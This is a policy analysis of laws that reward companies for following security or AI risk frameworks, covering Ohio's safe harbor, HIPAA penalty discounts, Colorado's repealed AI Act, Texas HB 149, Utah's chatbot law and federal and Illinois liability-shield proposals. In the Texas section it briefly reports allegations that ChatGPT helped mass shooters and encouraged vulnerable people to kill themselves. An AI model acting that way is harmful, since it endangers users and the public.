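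The case is a limited guide to how the law will work for newer breaches, but it shows a practical difference from Ohio's law. CLM's *Tennessee Raises the Bar on Data Breach Class Actions* explains that victims in Tennessee must now allege more than simple negligence from the start. A company can therefore use the law to challenge the complaint before discovery, without proving anything about its own security. Tennessee's law requires less of companies than Ohio's and is easier for them to use.

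### Why Ohio's defense is missing from the case law

Many negligence claims end before the safe harbor defense could matter. In January 2023, a federal judge in Ohio dismissed negligence and contract claims against a health system over a cyberattack but let the patients pursue unjust enrichment, breach of fiduciary duty and a declaratory judgment, according to Health Law Weekly's *U.S. Court in Ohio Allows Cyberattack Action to Proceed, But Trims Claims* (2023). A defendant that gets a negligence claim dismissed this way doesn't have to prove that it conformed to a cybersecurity framework. Ohio's defense also wouldn't have stopped the unjust enrichment claim.

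Courts also dismiss some breach cases because the victims can't show a concrete injury, but that is less likely to explain the lack of rulings on Ohio's safe harbor. In 2016 the federal appeals court that covers Ohio and Tennessee ruled that victims could sue if criminals had stolen their data and they had reasonably spent money or time protecting themselves. That case was against Nationwide, over the breach that led to Ohio's law.

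Many of the remaining cases settle. A company that tries to prove its defense has to pay lawyers and experts, show its security records to its opponents, and risk a public finding that it didn't follow its own program. Even if it wins, it may face the contract claims. Settling will often be cheaper, especially if an insurer is paying. The defense may still reduce the settlement amount, but people outside the negotiations wouldn't be able to tell.

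Hackett has suggested an explanation for the absence of rulings that is more favorable to the law, which is that it discourages some people from suing at all. This is possible, since a plaintiffs' lawyer who works for a share of the winnings has good reason to avoid a company with a well-documented program. If this were common, Ohio companies should face fewer suits per breach than similar companies in Michigan or Indiana, neither of which has such a law on Crowell & Moring's list. No one appears to have made that comparison, and the absence of rulings is just as consistent with hardly anyone using the law.

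### Have companies become more secure?

No published study seems to have measured whether any of these laws changed security budgets, the adoption of frameworks or the number of breaches. Curtiss, who favors such laws, says their effect "is yet to be seen." A good study would be hard to do because companies rarely publish what they spend on security. A company that sells in all 50 states also usually runs one security program, so Ohio's law might change its practices in other states too, or have no effect at all. Breach counts are hard to interpret because a company with better monitoring will detect and report more breaches.

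There is some evidence that binding rules work. In 2017 New York's Department of Financial Services began requiring banks, insurers and other financial companies to maintain security programs and meet specific duties, such as reporting serious incidents within 72 hours. *What Work?*, a Georgia Tech study, examined those rules with quasi-experiments. Researchers can't assign laws at random, so these compare groups that a law treats differently. The study found that the rules reduced breaches, but cautioned that the effect may not carry over to other settings.

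According to the study, its result may offer preliminary support for a model insurance security law that resembles New York's rules. Ohio's mandatory chapter for insurers follows that model. So the nearest thing to evidence on Ohio's approach supports the mandatory rules for insurers but doesn't cover the voluntary program for everyone else.

### The case for safe harbors, and the case against

Supporters focus on how a safe harbor affects a company's decisions before a breach. A security manager can seldom prove that a new tool will prevent an attack, but can tell the finance department that a documented program will help in court. Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security, whom Curtiss cites, argues that companies respond better to protection they can earn than to threats, and that incentives are easier to pass than mandates. The center also publishes one of the listed frameworks,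 and in *Texas Becomes Fifth Safe Harbor State* (2025) it welcomed the Texas law for recognizing that framework. NFIB, the small-business lobby, likewise says in *Small Business Owners Thank Texas Legislature for Sending Cybersecurity Bill* (2025) that the law encourages its members to invest in security.

The political argument that a voluntary law may do more good than a mandate that never passes is probably right. But an incentive works only if the reward is large enough to change a decision, and here it often looks small. Ohio's defense is expensive to prove, and many claims can proceed despite it. Connecticut's law offers almost no protection. Companies that already followed a framework receive the protection without improving their security, while the most careless ones may not know the law exists.

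Consumer advocates can object that a person whose data is stolen loses a negligence claim, and gets nothing in return, if the company conformed to a flexible framework but still made a mistake that a jury would call careless. The company also picks the framework. Curtiss supports such defenses but warns that a loosely written one could let hospitals avoid lawsuits "while shirking their responsibilities to patients," and criticizes Utah for requiring only reasonable compliance with a program.

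Supporters can answer that hackers will get into some well-run companies, and that suing those companies doesn't make anyone's data safer. Curtiss adds that hospitals would pass the cost of constant lawsuits on to patients, but doesn't estimate how much. This argument partly works for Ohio's law, because a company that writes a security program but doesn't follow it hasn't complied and should lose the defense. It doesn't work for the class action limits in Tennessee and Nebraska. A victim there can still sue alone, but few lawyers will take a case over the price of a year's credit monitoring, and the company doesn't have to improve its security in return for the protection.

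## Laws that tell the regulator to consider a company's use of a standard

A legislature can also require the regulator to consider a company's use of a voluntary standard when it penalizes the company for breaking some other rule. Following the standard may reduce the company's fine, whereas Ohio's safe harbor offers a complete defense to some claims.

This design needs a binding rule, because otherwise there is no penalty to reduce. In US healthcare, that rule is the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a 1996 federal law. It requires hospitals, insurers and many of their contractors to protect electronic patient records, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can fine those that don't.

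### The 2021 amendment

Public Law 116-321 added the duty to consider in January 2021. Under Congress' *H.R. 7898* (2020), the bill that became the law, HHS "shall consider" whether a company has "adequately demonstrated" that it had recognized security practices in place for at least the previous 12 months. HHS must do this when it sets a fine, decides how long an audit should last or negotiates a settlement. The practices "may" lead to a lighter result, so HHS can consider them without changing the result.

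Recognized security practices include NIST guidance such as the Cybersecurity Framework, and recommendations that HHS and the healthcare industry developed together under a 2015 law. Other cybersecurity programs count if regulations under another statute recognize them. The company chooses which practices to use.

The amendment places duties only on HHS, which must consider the evidence a company submits, so no company can violate it. Congress barred HHS from increasing a fine or extending an audit because a company lacks recognized practices, and made clear that a company isn't liable for choosing not to adopt them.

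The Security Rule still applies to everyone it covered before. HIPAA Guide's *OCR Issues Guidance on HITECH Recognized Security Practices* explains that the practices don't exempt a company from penalties and count only in Security Rule cases. A clinic that gave a patient's file to a reporter would get no credit for its security practices, because the disclosure would break a separate privacy rule.

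The College of Healthcare Information Management Executives (CHIME), which represents hospital technology chiefs, says the amendment was "a direct result of CHIME advocacy" (*HIPAA Security Proposed Rule Cheat Sheet*, 2025). In April 2022 HHS asked the public how it should consider the practices, but it doesn't appear to have followed up with a rule or a formula for the discount.

### Four fines, two discounts

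HHS's *Resolution Agreements*, a list of its enforcement cases, shows only four fines for security failures between the amendment and August 2025. HHS settled the other security cases. The four fined companies all tried to show that they had recognized security practices in place, and two succeeded.

Providence Medical Institute, a group of doctors' offices in California, bought an orthopedic practice in 2016. Ransomware hit the practice on three consecutive Sundays in early 2018 and compromised the records of 85,000 people. The practice used obsolete operating systems, and its staff shared logins that gave everyone administrator access. Nobody changed the stolen passwords after the first two attacks, according to HHS's *Providence Medical Institute Notice of Proposed Determination* (2024). HHS calculated a fine of $300,000, then reduced it by 20 percent because Providence had shown that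 it followed the healthcare recommendations.

A business consultant stopped working for Gulf Coast Pain Consultants, a chain of pain clinics with 126 employees, in August 2018. Over the next six months, the consultant got into the chain's records system three times and accessed the data of about 34,310 patients. HHS found that the chain had no proper procedure for ending the access of people who left, and that it didn't complete an adequate risk analysis until September 2022. HHS still reduced the chain's fine by 15 percent for practices based on NIST's guidance.

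HHS did not reduce Children's Hospital Colorado's penalty. In 2017 the hospital's help desk switched off two-factor login for a doctor's email account and forgot to switch it back on. In 2020 two employees approved login requests that they hadn't made. The hospital sent HHS evidence of its practices in 2021, but when HHS asked again in 2022, the hospital only referred to its earlier answers.

HHS also rejected the eyeglass seller Warby Parker's claim. In 2018 attackers used credential stuffing, trying large numbers of usernames and passwords on the company's website, and reached the accounts of nearly 198,000 people. According to HHS's *Notice of Proposed Determination* (2024), the company still hadn't done an adequate risk analysis almost six years later. HHS reported that Warby Parker gave up its right to a hearing, so no judge reviewed the rejection.

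| Company | Fine at daily or per-person rates | Fine after yearly caps | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providence | About $680,000 | $300,000 | $240,000 |
| Gulf Coast | About $4.3 million | $1.4 million | $1.19 million |
| Children's Hospital Colorado | Over $16 million | $548,265 | $548,265 |
| Warby Parker | About $5.9 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

The annual caps reduced penalties far more than recognized practices did. In these cases HHS charged about $1,400 for each day of a violation, or for each person affected by one, but no more than $100,000 per year for each provision the company broke. Gulf Coast's recognized practices saved it $210,000. The caps saved it about $2.9 million, and would have done so whether or not it followed NIST standards.

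Both companies apparently earned their discounts for security they had long after the failures that led to the fines. The amendment refers to "the previous 12 months" but doesn't specify what date they are counted back from. HHS asked Providence for its evidence in August 2021, more than three years after the ransomware attack, and asked Gulf Coast in July 2024, more than five years after it discovered its breach. Such discounts may do some good, since a company under investigation for six years has a reason to improve its security. But they give companies little reason to prevent the first breach, because a company can wait until afterward to improve and still qualify.

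The notices also contain very little reasoning. HHS discussed the practices briefly in each one and didn't explain which practices counted, what the two unsuccessful companies lacked, or why one discount was 20 percent and the other 15. A hospital planning its security budget therefore can't estimate what the credit is worth. The unexplained rejections might even be open to challenge, because the D.C. Circuit told another agency that claiming to have considered something isn't enough.

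### Settlements and audits

The amendment may have more effect on settlements, which are much more common than fines. In April, HHS (2026) announced settlements in four ransomware investigations at once. In July, HHS (2026) described a settlement with OSF Healthcare, an Illinois hospital system, as its 21st ransomware enforcement action. But the parties negotiate settlement amounts in private, so outsiders usually can't tell whether recognized practices lowered them.

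The promise of shorter audits has mattered little because HHS has done few audits. In its compliance report for 2024, HHS told Congress that it had started no audits. The department's inspector general had already criticized its audit program in November 2024, finding that earlier audits had checked only 8 of 180 requirements in the HIPAA rules and none of the physical or technical safeguards.

No study seems to have tested whether the amendment led healthcare companies to adopt better security.

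### A rule that required only "a mechanism"

A discount on a fine is also worth less if the regulator has trouble imposing the fine. In the month the amendment became law, HHS lost a major case over a penalty against the University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center.

The case involved three unencrypted devices, according to Mondaq's *Perfection Not Required*. In 2012, a thief stole a faculty member's laptop with data on 29,021 people, and a trainee lost a USB drive with data on more than 2,000. The next year, a visiting researcher lost another drive with data on nearly 3,600. HHS fined the hospital $4,348,000.

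The Security Rule let an organization decide whether encryption was reasonable and appropriate for it. If so, the organization had to "implement a mechanism" to encrypt patient data. M.D. Anderson had decided that it needed encryption. Its policy required staff to encrypt their devices, and it gave them the tools to do so. HHS argued that this wasn't enough because the hospital had failed to encrypt the data on the three devices.

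The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, disagreed. It held that the policy and the tools were a mechanism, and that the rule didn't require the mechanism to be "bulletproof" or require the hospital to enforce it "rigorously" (McGuireWoods, 2021).

The court gave three other grounds for its decision in *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021), each sufficient by itself. HHS had misread the rule on disclosing patient data, which in the court's view covered a loss or theft only if someone outside the hospital received the data. It had also penalized M.D. Anderson while not penalizing others for similar conduct, and it had miscalculated the penalty. HHS had already conceded that it couldn't defend a fine above $450,000, but the court threw out the entire fine.

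The Petrie-Flom Center (2021), a health law center at Harvard, sharply criticized the ruling. It argued that HHS had punished the hospital for failing to take further steps after the hospital decided it needed them, not for being imperfect. This seems right as a matter of safety, because under the court's reading a hospital could comply with the rule by having a policy that much of its staff ignored. The court's reading of the text is harder to fault, because HHS wrote the rule and could have written "encrypt patient data" if it meant that.

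The wording of NIST's AI framework is a little better in this respect. Manage 2.4, the subcategory on switching off a misbehaving AI system, calls for mechanisms that are "in place and applied." If a law made that subcategory binding, a utility would have trouble defending itself if its operators had an off switch but didn't use it when they should have. If a statute required only "a mechanism" for shutdown, the utility could try the argument that succeeded for M.D. Anderson.

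HHS responded by proposing a stricter rule, and CHIME's summary lists court decisions among the reasons for the proposal. *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) would require encryption in most cases and remove much of the choice that the current rule gives organizations. It would also add a yearly compliance audit and more detailed requirements for risk analysis, according to Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2026). HHS aimed to issue a final rule in May 2026 but hadn't done so by the start of June.

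### A bigger discount that almost nobody gets

Federal criminal law offers companies a much larger reduction. Under the US Sentencing Commission's separate guidelines for organizations, in place since 1991, a judge starts with a base fine, which often reflects what the company gained or what its victims lost. The judge then multiplies it by a range that depends on a "culpability score." Every company starts with five points, which gives a multiplier between 1 and 2. An effective compliance and ethics program removes three points and lowers the multiplier to between 0.4 and 0.8. With a base fine of $10 million, the program would reduce the recommended range from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

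To qualify for the credit, the company must set standards, train its staff, monitor their conduct, give them a safe way to report crimes, and discipline offenders. Under the Commission's commentary, a failure to follow "applicable industry practice" counts against the company, so a judge could treat neglect of a recognized AI framework as a sign of a weak program. A company loses the credit if it unreasonably delays reporting the crime, and often if senior managers took part in the crime.

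In a 2022 review of the guidelines, the Commission found that only 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced since 1992 had received the credit. Nearly 90 percent of the sentenced organizations had no compliance program, and about 70 percent had fewer than 50 employees.

These numbers leave out the companies that prosecutors never charged, so they don't show that the incentive is worthless. In 2012 the Justice Department prosecuted a Morgan Stanley executive who had secretly enriched himself and a Chinese official, but it declined to charge the bank. Prosecutors pointed out that the bank had trained the executive on the anti-bribery law seven times and reminded him of it at least 35 times. A compliance program that thorough may help a company avoid charges, so that it never reaches sentencing. In September 2024 the department added questions about how a company manages the risks of its AI to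 the guidance that prosecutors use when deciding whether to charge a company.

So the strict test at sentencing probably matters less than the earlier decision whether to bring charges, which prosecutors make with wide discretion and often without publishing their reasons.

### Codes of conduct under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets regulators fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, they must give "due regard" to 11 factors, including whether the company adheres to an approved code of conduct or holds an approved certification (Article 83(2)(j)).

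These codes involve more checking than HHS's recognized practices. An industry group usually writes the code, and a regulator has to approve it. For private companies, an accredited body then monitors the members and can suspend one that breaks the rules, possibly before any regulator considers a fine.

A company that joins a code and then breaks it can also face a larger fine, because European regulators' 2017 guidance treats the breach as possible evidence of negligence. In the HIPAA amendment, by contrast, Congress barred HHS from increasing a fine over missing practices.

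No well-known GDPR fine appears to have depended on Article 83(2)(j), partly because codes were slow to arrive. A regulator can't credit a company for following an approved code if none covers its business. Regulators approved the first code covering several countries, for cloud providers, in May 2021, three years after the GDPR took effect.

### What mitigation would be worth in an AI law

The EU's AI Act contains a similar clause for developers of general-purpose AI models. When the European Commission sets a developer's fine, it must take into account any commitments the developer made in a code of practice. The Act doesn't specify how much those commitments reduce the fine.

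The size of the penalty discount matters a great deal. Suppose a state can fine a recruiting firm $100,000 for failing to test its hiring software for bias, and the attorney general must consider whether the firm followed NIST's AI framework. A discount like those HHS gave would save the firm $15,000 to $20,000. If the firm had a 2 percent chance of being fined in a given year, the discount would be worth at most $400 a year, far less than the cost of doing what the framework recommends. The discount would therefore give the firm little reason to follow the framework, though it might still do so to please its customers or avoid lawsuits.

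A legislature could offer a larger penalty reduction, perhaps the 60 percent available under the sentencing guidelines. That would make violations cheaper for the firms that qualify, so the law would need a stricter test for qualifying. NIST's AI framework has no certification, so the attorney general would have to judge a firm's own paperwork, much as HHS did.

The statute should also specify the date as of which a firm's practices are judged. If the aim is to prevent harm, the firm should have to show that it was following the framework when it skipped the bias test. To reward repairs as well, the legislature could give a smaller, separate credit for improvements made afterwards. It could also require the attorney general to publish the amount of each discount and the reasons for it, so that other firms can see what they have to do.

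Mitigation has one clear advantage over a safe harbor like Ohio's because it doesn't weaken victims' claims. The HIPAA amendment reduces only what a company owes the government, and patients can still bring any claims state law gives them. If reducing fines for companies that follow an AI framework made no one safer, the state would collect somewhat less money, but a rejected job applicant could still sue.

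## Safe harbors in AI laws

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have imposed a duty on a recruiting firm that screens applicants with AI, and given the firm two ways to defend itself if accused of breaching it. Governor Jared Polis signed the Act on May 17, 2024, but the legislature replaced it before any company had to comply. Ohio's cybersecurity law offers a defense without imposing a duty. Montana's AI clause imposes a duty but provides no defense and puts nobody in charge of enforcement.

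### Colorado's duty and its two protections

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Deployers had to "use reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which roughly means unlawful bias in the system's results. Developers had a matching duty. Deployers, apart from some small businesses, also had to run a risk management program and complete a yearly impact assessment. If a deployer found that its system had discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

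The NIST AI RMF mattered mainly for the risk management program, which had to be "reasonable considering" the company's size and complexity, the nature of its AI systems, the data they processed, and the guidance in the RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework.

Colorado's clause is stricter than Montana's, although both use a form of "consider." Montana requires the company's policy to consider the framework, while Colorado would have made the framework part of the test of whether the program was reasonable, so in practice the attorney general or a judge would have considered it. A firm would have gained nothing by writing "rejected" beside every NIST subcategory, because a judge would have compared its program with NIST's advice. The judge could still have excused a small firm for doing less than NIST advised.

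Much of Montana's clause, including the phrase "consequential decision," probably came from this Act, but Montana's legislature left out both the enforcement and the duty to carry out the program.

Colorado's first protection was a rebuttable presumption. If the attorney general sued, the court would presume that the firm had used reasonable care as long as it had complied with the section on deployers and any rules the attorney general had issued. This probably protected firms less than it seems to, because the attorney general would have had to prove carelessness anyway. The presumption mainly meant that the state needed evidence that a firm had been careless despite doing the assessments, notices and reviews. It was also circular if read literally, because the section on deployers included the duty of reasonable care. A judge would presumably have checked compliance only with the more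 specific duties.

The second protection was an affirmative defense with two conditions. The company had to discover and cure the violation through feedback it had encouraged, an internal review, or adversarial testing, in which people attack a system to find its faults. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance" with a recognized framework. Suppose the recruiting firm's yearly test showed that its software was screening out older applicants. If the firm fixed the problem and could prove that it followed a framework, the state's case would fail. The firm would probably have no defense if a newspaper found the problem first. The defense therefore rewarded companies for looking for their own mistakes, which Ohio's law does only indirectly.

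Proving compliance could have been difficult. The clause on the risk program let a company use NIST's framework "or" ISO/IEC 42001, but the defense joined the two with "and," so a company that relied on them apparently had to follow both. The company could instead choose another recognized framework at least as strict as the Act. NIST's framework also has no certificate a company could show as proof.

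Both of Colorado's protections applied only when the attorney general sued. Rejected applicants couldn't sue under the Act, but they could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, where the firm couldn't use either protection. Colorado's safe harbor, unlike Ohio's, therefore didn't weaken any claims victims already had.

The state could also have enforced the duty. The attorney general could have required a company to hand over its risk policy and impact assessments within 90 days, and a violation would have counted as an unfair trade practice under the state's consumer protection law. The Act never took effect, so it is unknown whether it would have changed what companies did.

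### The repeal

When Polis signed the law, he warned of a "complex compliance regime," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Legislators tried and failed to rewrite the Act in 2025, but they delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026. In October 2025 Polis set up a working group, which published a proposal in March 2026.

Colorado also faced pressure from outside the state. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that criticized Colorado's Act by name and told the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act. The suit claimed that the Act violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group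 that supports state AI laws. The Justice Department then asked to join on xAI's side. Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe this as the first time federal authorities had joined a suit against a state AI law, in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026).

Colorado's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement, and the judge made the agreement an order. The state could not enforce the Act or open an investigation until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order also covered any replacement the legislature passed that session.

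On May 14, 2026, Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless the courts delay it. The legislature dropped the duty of reasonable care, the risk management program, the impact assessments, the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, and the affirmative defense. The new law mostly requires disclosure. A recruiting firm, for example, must give notice that it uses automated technology in its decisions and send a rejected applicant an explanation within 30 days. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable." Violations can cost up to $20,000 each, but until 2030 a company usually gets 60 days to fix a problem first.

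In 2024, the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon told clients in *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* that the Act had "strong safe harbors." But after the statute changed, the firm argued in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) that losing the defense "isn't as significant as it appears," because the new obligations are clearer.

Both statements are reasonable. A safe harbor is valuable when the duty is vague, because a company can't be sure what a court will call careless. The duty to send a letter within 30 days leaves much less doubt, and having followed NIST's framework would be a poor excuse for not sending it. The serious loss for safety was Colorado's repeal of the original duty. If the state had repealed only the defense, the recruiting firm would still have had to run its program and assess its software every year.

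*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), by another law firm, Goodwin, argues that the new law may push companies toward the same measures anyway. When someone sues over discrimination under other state laws, the court must now divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to fault, and contracts can no longer shift that liability from one to the other. A recruiting firm that can't make its software vendor pay for the firm's own mistakes has a reason to test the software and keep records. This is plausible, and the new explanations might help rejected applicants realize that they have a claim, but the pressure on companies depends on how likely applicants are to sue.

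Shook, Hardy & Bacon also expects that many companies had already adopted procedures for the old Act and must now decide whether to keep them. A survey of those companies would be useful. If most of them dropped their impact assessments, that would suggest they had been doing them because of the duty.

### What a defense is worth

A company can estimate the value of a defense from the liability costs it would expect to avoid. Suppose the company has a 5 percent chance each year of a serious AI incident and, if one occurs, a 40 percent chance of being liable for $20 million. Its expected cost is 0.05 × 0.40 × $20 million, or $400,000 a year. A defense that works half the time is therefore worth $200,000 a year.

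Now suppose victims rarely manage to sue, so the chance of liability is only 4 percent. The expected cost falls to $40,000, and the same defense is worth $20,000. If following the framework costs $150,000 a year, an identically worded safe harbor gives the company a good reason to follow it in the first case and almost none in the second.

So far this assumes that following the framework has no effect on safety. If it cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 5 to 4 percent, the results at a 40 percent chance of liability look like this, assuming that victims suffer the whole $20 million and that a liable company pays all of it:

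| Expected yearly amount | No framework | Framework, no defense | Framework with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Company pays victims | $400,000 | $320,000 | $160,000 |
| Company pays to follow framework | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Company's total cost | $400,000 | $470,000 | $310,000 |
| Harm left with victims | $600,000 | $480,000 | $640,000 |

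Here the safe harbor works as its supporters hope, because the company follows a framework that it would otherwise save money by ignoring. Following the framework costs $150,000 and reduces expected harm by $200,000. But victims as a group end up $40,000 worse off, because they lose more in compensation than they gain in safety. A legislature could reasonably accept this tradeoff, but it should be aware of it.

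The defense also gives the company less reason to go beyond the framework. Cutting the chance of an incident by another percentage point would save the company $80,000 in expected liability without the defense, but only $40,000 with it. A safe harbor is therefore most dangerous when the framework leaves out an important precaution, because the company has less reason to find that precaution itself.

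These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones for AI. They leave out the cost of proving the defense in court, which would reduce its value, and the reputational damage from an incident, which gives a company a reason to be careful regardless of the law. Whatever the exact figures, the defense can never be worth more than the liability it removes, so a legislature that wants companies to follow a framework first has to consider how large that liability is.

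### Texas requires bad intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or HB 149, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Earlier drafts contained a broad set of rules for private companies, but the legislature removed them before passing the bill, according to *Texas TRAIGA Compliance Requirements*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. Most companies now face only a short list of prohibited uses, and nearly all of these prohibitions depend on intent.

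The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, for example, bans developing or deploying an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Another provision bans AI made with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and adds that unequal results alone don't show that intent. If the recruiting firm's software rejects older applicants by accident, the firm hasn't violated HB 149, even if it never tested the software. On discrimination, the law requires companies only to avoid doing it on purpose, though Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) describes the law as imposing "meaningful duties" on private companies.

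Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The office must first give the company notice and 60 days to fix the violation. If the company fixes it in that time, confirms the fix in writing and changes its policies to prevent a repeat, it faces no suit. Otherwise, penalties run from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, with up to $40,000 a day for violations that continue.

HB 149 also has a defense that resembles Colorado's. A company isn't liable if it discovers the violation through feedback, through testing, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review. Only the internal review route requires the company to substantially comply with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. Colorado's defense expressly required the company to cure the violation. HB 149 has no such express requirement, though a company that knowingly continued the violation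 would look as if it intended the harm.

A defense for companies that discover their own violations makes sense when people can break the law by accident, but it fits badly with a law about intent. A company that deliberately built a chatbot to encourage suicide would already know what it had done. The defense might help a large company whose compliance staff caught a few employees doing something the managers had not approved, but such cases should be rare. The law also contains a presumption that a company used reasonable care "as required under this chapter," although the prohibitions on companies apply only to intentional conduct. The phrase is probably left over from the earlier drafts.

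In the calculation above, a company with no bad intent has almost no chance of being held liable, and the cure period lowers that chance further. The defense is then worth almost nothing, so it gives companies almost no reason to follow NIST.

HB 149 separately protects a company when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a similar protection, which would stop states from penalizing AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. Such protections don't require developers to do anything in return, so they can't encourage any particular precaution.

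### How Texas has gone after AI companies

No public enforcement action appears to rest on HB 149 so far, though Texas has taken action over AI before. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton was the first state attorney general to bring a consumer protection case specifically about AI, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). In 2024 his office settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals AI for summarizing patients' records, over allegedly misleading claims about how rarely its product's output contained made-up information.

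On October 23, 2026, Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, reports that the suit accuses the company of deceiving and harming Texans. Paxton's office alleged that ChatGPT had helped mass shooters, made children addicted to it, and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. It asked the court to order OpenAI to block minors from the product and to get a court-chosen evaluator's approval for new models. Press accounts describe it as a consumer protection case and don't mention HB 149.

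The older law gives the state several advantages. Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) explains that it lets the attorney general demand documents and take sworn testimony before filing a suit. Unlike HB 149, the older law has no 60-day cure period. The state can also win by showing that OpenAI misled people about safety, whereas under HB 149 it would have to show that the company intended to encourage suicide or violence. HB 149's defense covers only violations of HB 149, so OpenAI could follow NIST's profile perfectly and still face claims under the older law.

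The suit is weaker evidence of how strong the older law is. Klibanoff points out that Paxton was running for the US Senate with money from Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI, so politics may have influenced the decision to sue. In *Texas's lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI's misleading safety claims*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the concerns credible but thinks several allegations lack strong evidence or have legal weaknesses.

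### Utah's defense for mental health chatbots

Utah's approach is narrower and better matched to its subject. HB 452, in force since May 2025, applies to chatbots that hold conversations like those between a patient and a therapist. Suppliers must tell users they are talking to AI, may not sell users' health information, and face limits on advertising to them. The state's consumer protection division can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation.

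The law also offers suppliers an affirmative defense. To qualify, a supplier must write a policy, file it with the state, follow it, and keep records of how it developed the chatbot. The policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in developing the product, how the supplier responds when a user is in danger, and how it puts users' safety ahead of profit and time spent in the app. The supplier must also test the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards to make sure it poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed professional.

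Utah's last condition compares the chatbot with a human therapist. Few of the frameworks that AI laws cite contain anything as definite, and NIST's lets each company choose its own level of acceptable risk. Comparing a chatbot with a therapist is hard, because therapists' results vary and nobody has agreed on a test, but a company couldn't meet the condition just by setting itself a lenient risk limit. Filing the policy also fixes it in advance, so the company can't write one after something goes wrong.

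The legislature put the defense in the state's licensing law for mental health professionals, and it seems aimed mainly at claims that a chatbot practices therapy without a license. Such a claim could threaten the supplier's entire product, so the defense is potentially far more valuable than protection from a $2,500 fine. That gives a serious supplier a reason to qualify for it. The defense is less useful for a general chatbot that people happen to use for emotional support, because its supplier may not need it. The defense also does not appear to block an ordinary negligence suit by a harmed user.

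No court seems to have ruled on Utah's safe harbor defense, and the state doesn't appear to have published how many companies have filed a policy. When Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over its My AI chatbot, it relied on broader consumer protection and privacy laws, much as Texas did against OpenAI.

### Immunity in return for disclosure

Other proposals would have given AI developers much stronger protection. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in Congress. It covered AI that professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use to serve clients. If an AI tool's mistake led a doctor to harm a patient, the patient could generally have sued the doctor but not the developer.

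To qualify for immunity, the developer would have had to publish a model card, which describes a model and its test results, and the specification for how the model should behave. It could have blacked out trade secrets unrelated to safety. It would also have had to document the product's known failures and update the documents within 30 days of finding a new failure. The immunity would not have covered recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

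Lummis argued that clear rules would encourage safer AI while leaving professionals in charge of their own judgments. Her argument has some merit, because a doctor who knows where a tool fails can check its answers there. Critics replied that the bill shifted too much of the risk onto professionals. A doctor can't inspect a model's training or repair the model, but the developer can. The bill would give developers a stronger reason to describe a flaw than to fix it. It does not appear to have received a committee vote, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

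Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill, would have gone further by shielding developers of the largest models from liability for "critical harms," such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Wired reported that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said this kind of approach focused on the most serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic objected that transparency should come with accountability, not replace it.

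If a developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 billion disaster, and a 40 percent chance of being held liable for it, its expected liability cost is $400,000 a year. The shield would remove most of that cost in exchange for reports that the large developers mostly publish anyway. Those developers would then have less to lose from a merely careless mistake.

SB 3444 covered the largest AI developers, which could pay a $1 billion judgment. That weakens an argument a supporter could make for the bill, that liability does little to prevent disasters on this scale because a company can't pay out more than it owns. SB 3444 did not become law. The legislature instead passed SB 315, which requires large developers to hire outside auditors, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

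### California's shrinking shield

California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models as safe. The first version of the bill to address AI made certification an affirmative defense to claims that the AI had caused injury or property damage. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's versions, shows that an amendment replaced the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had used reasonable care. Later versions dropped the presumption too.

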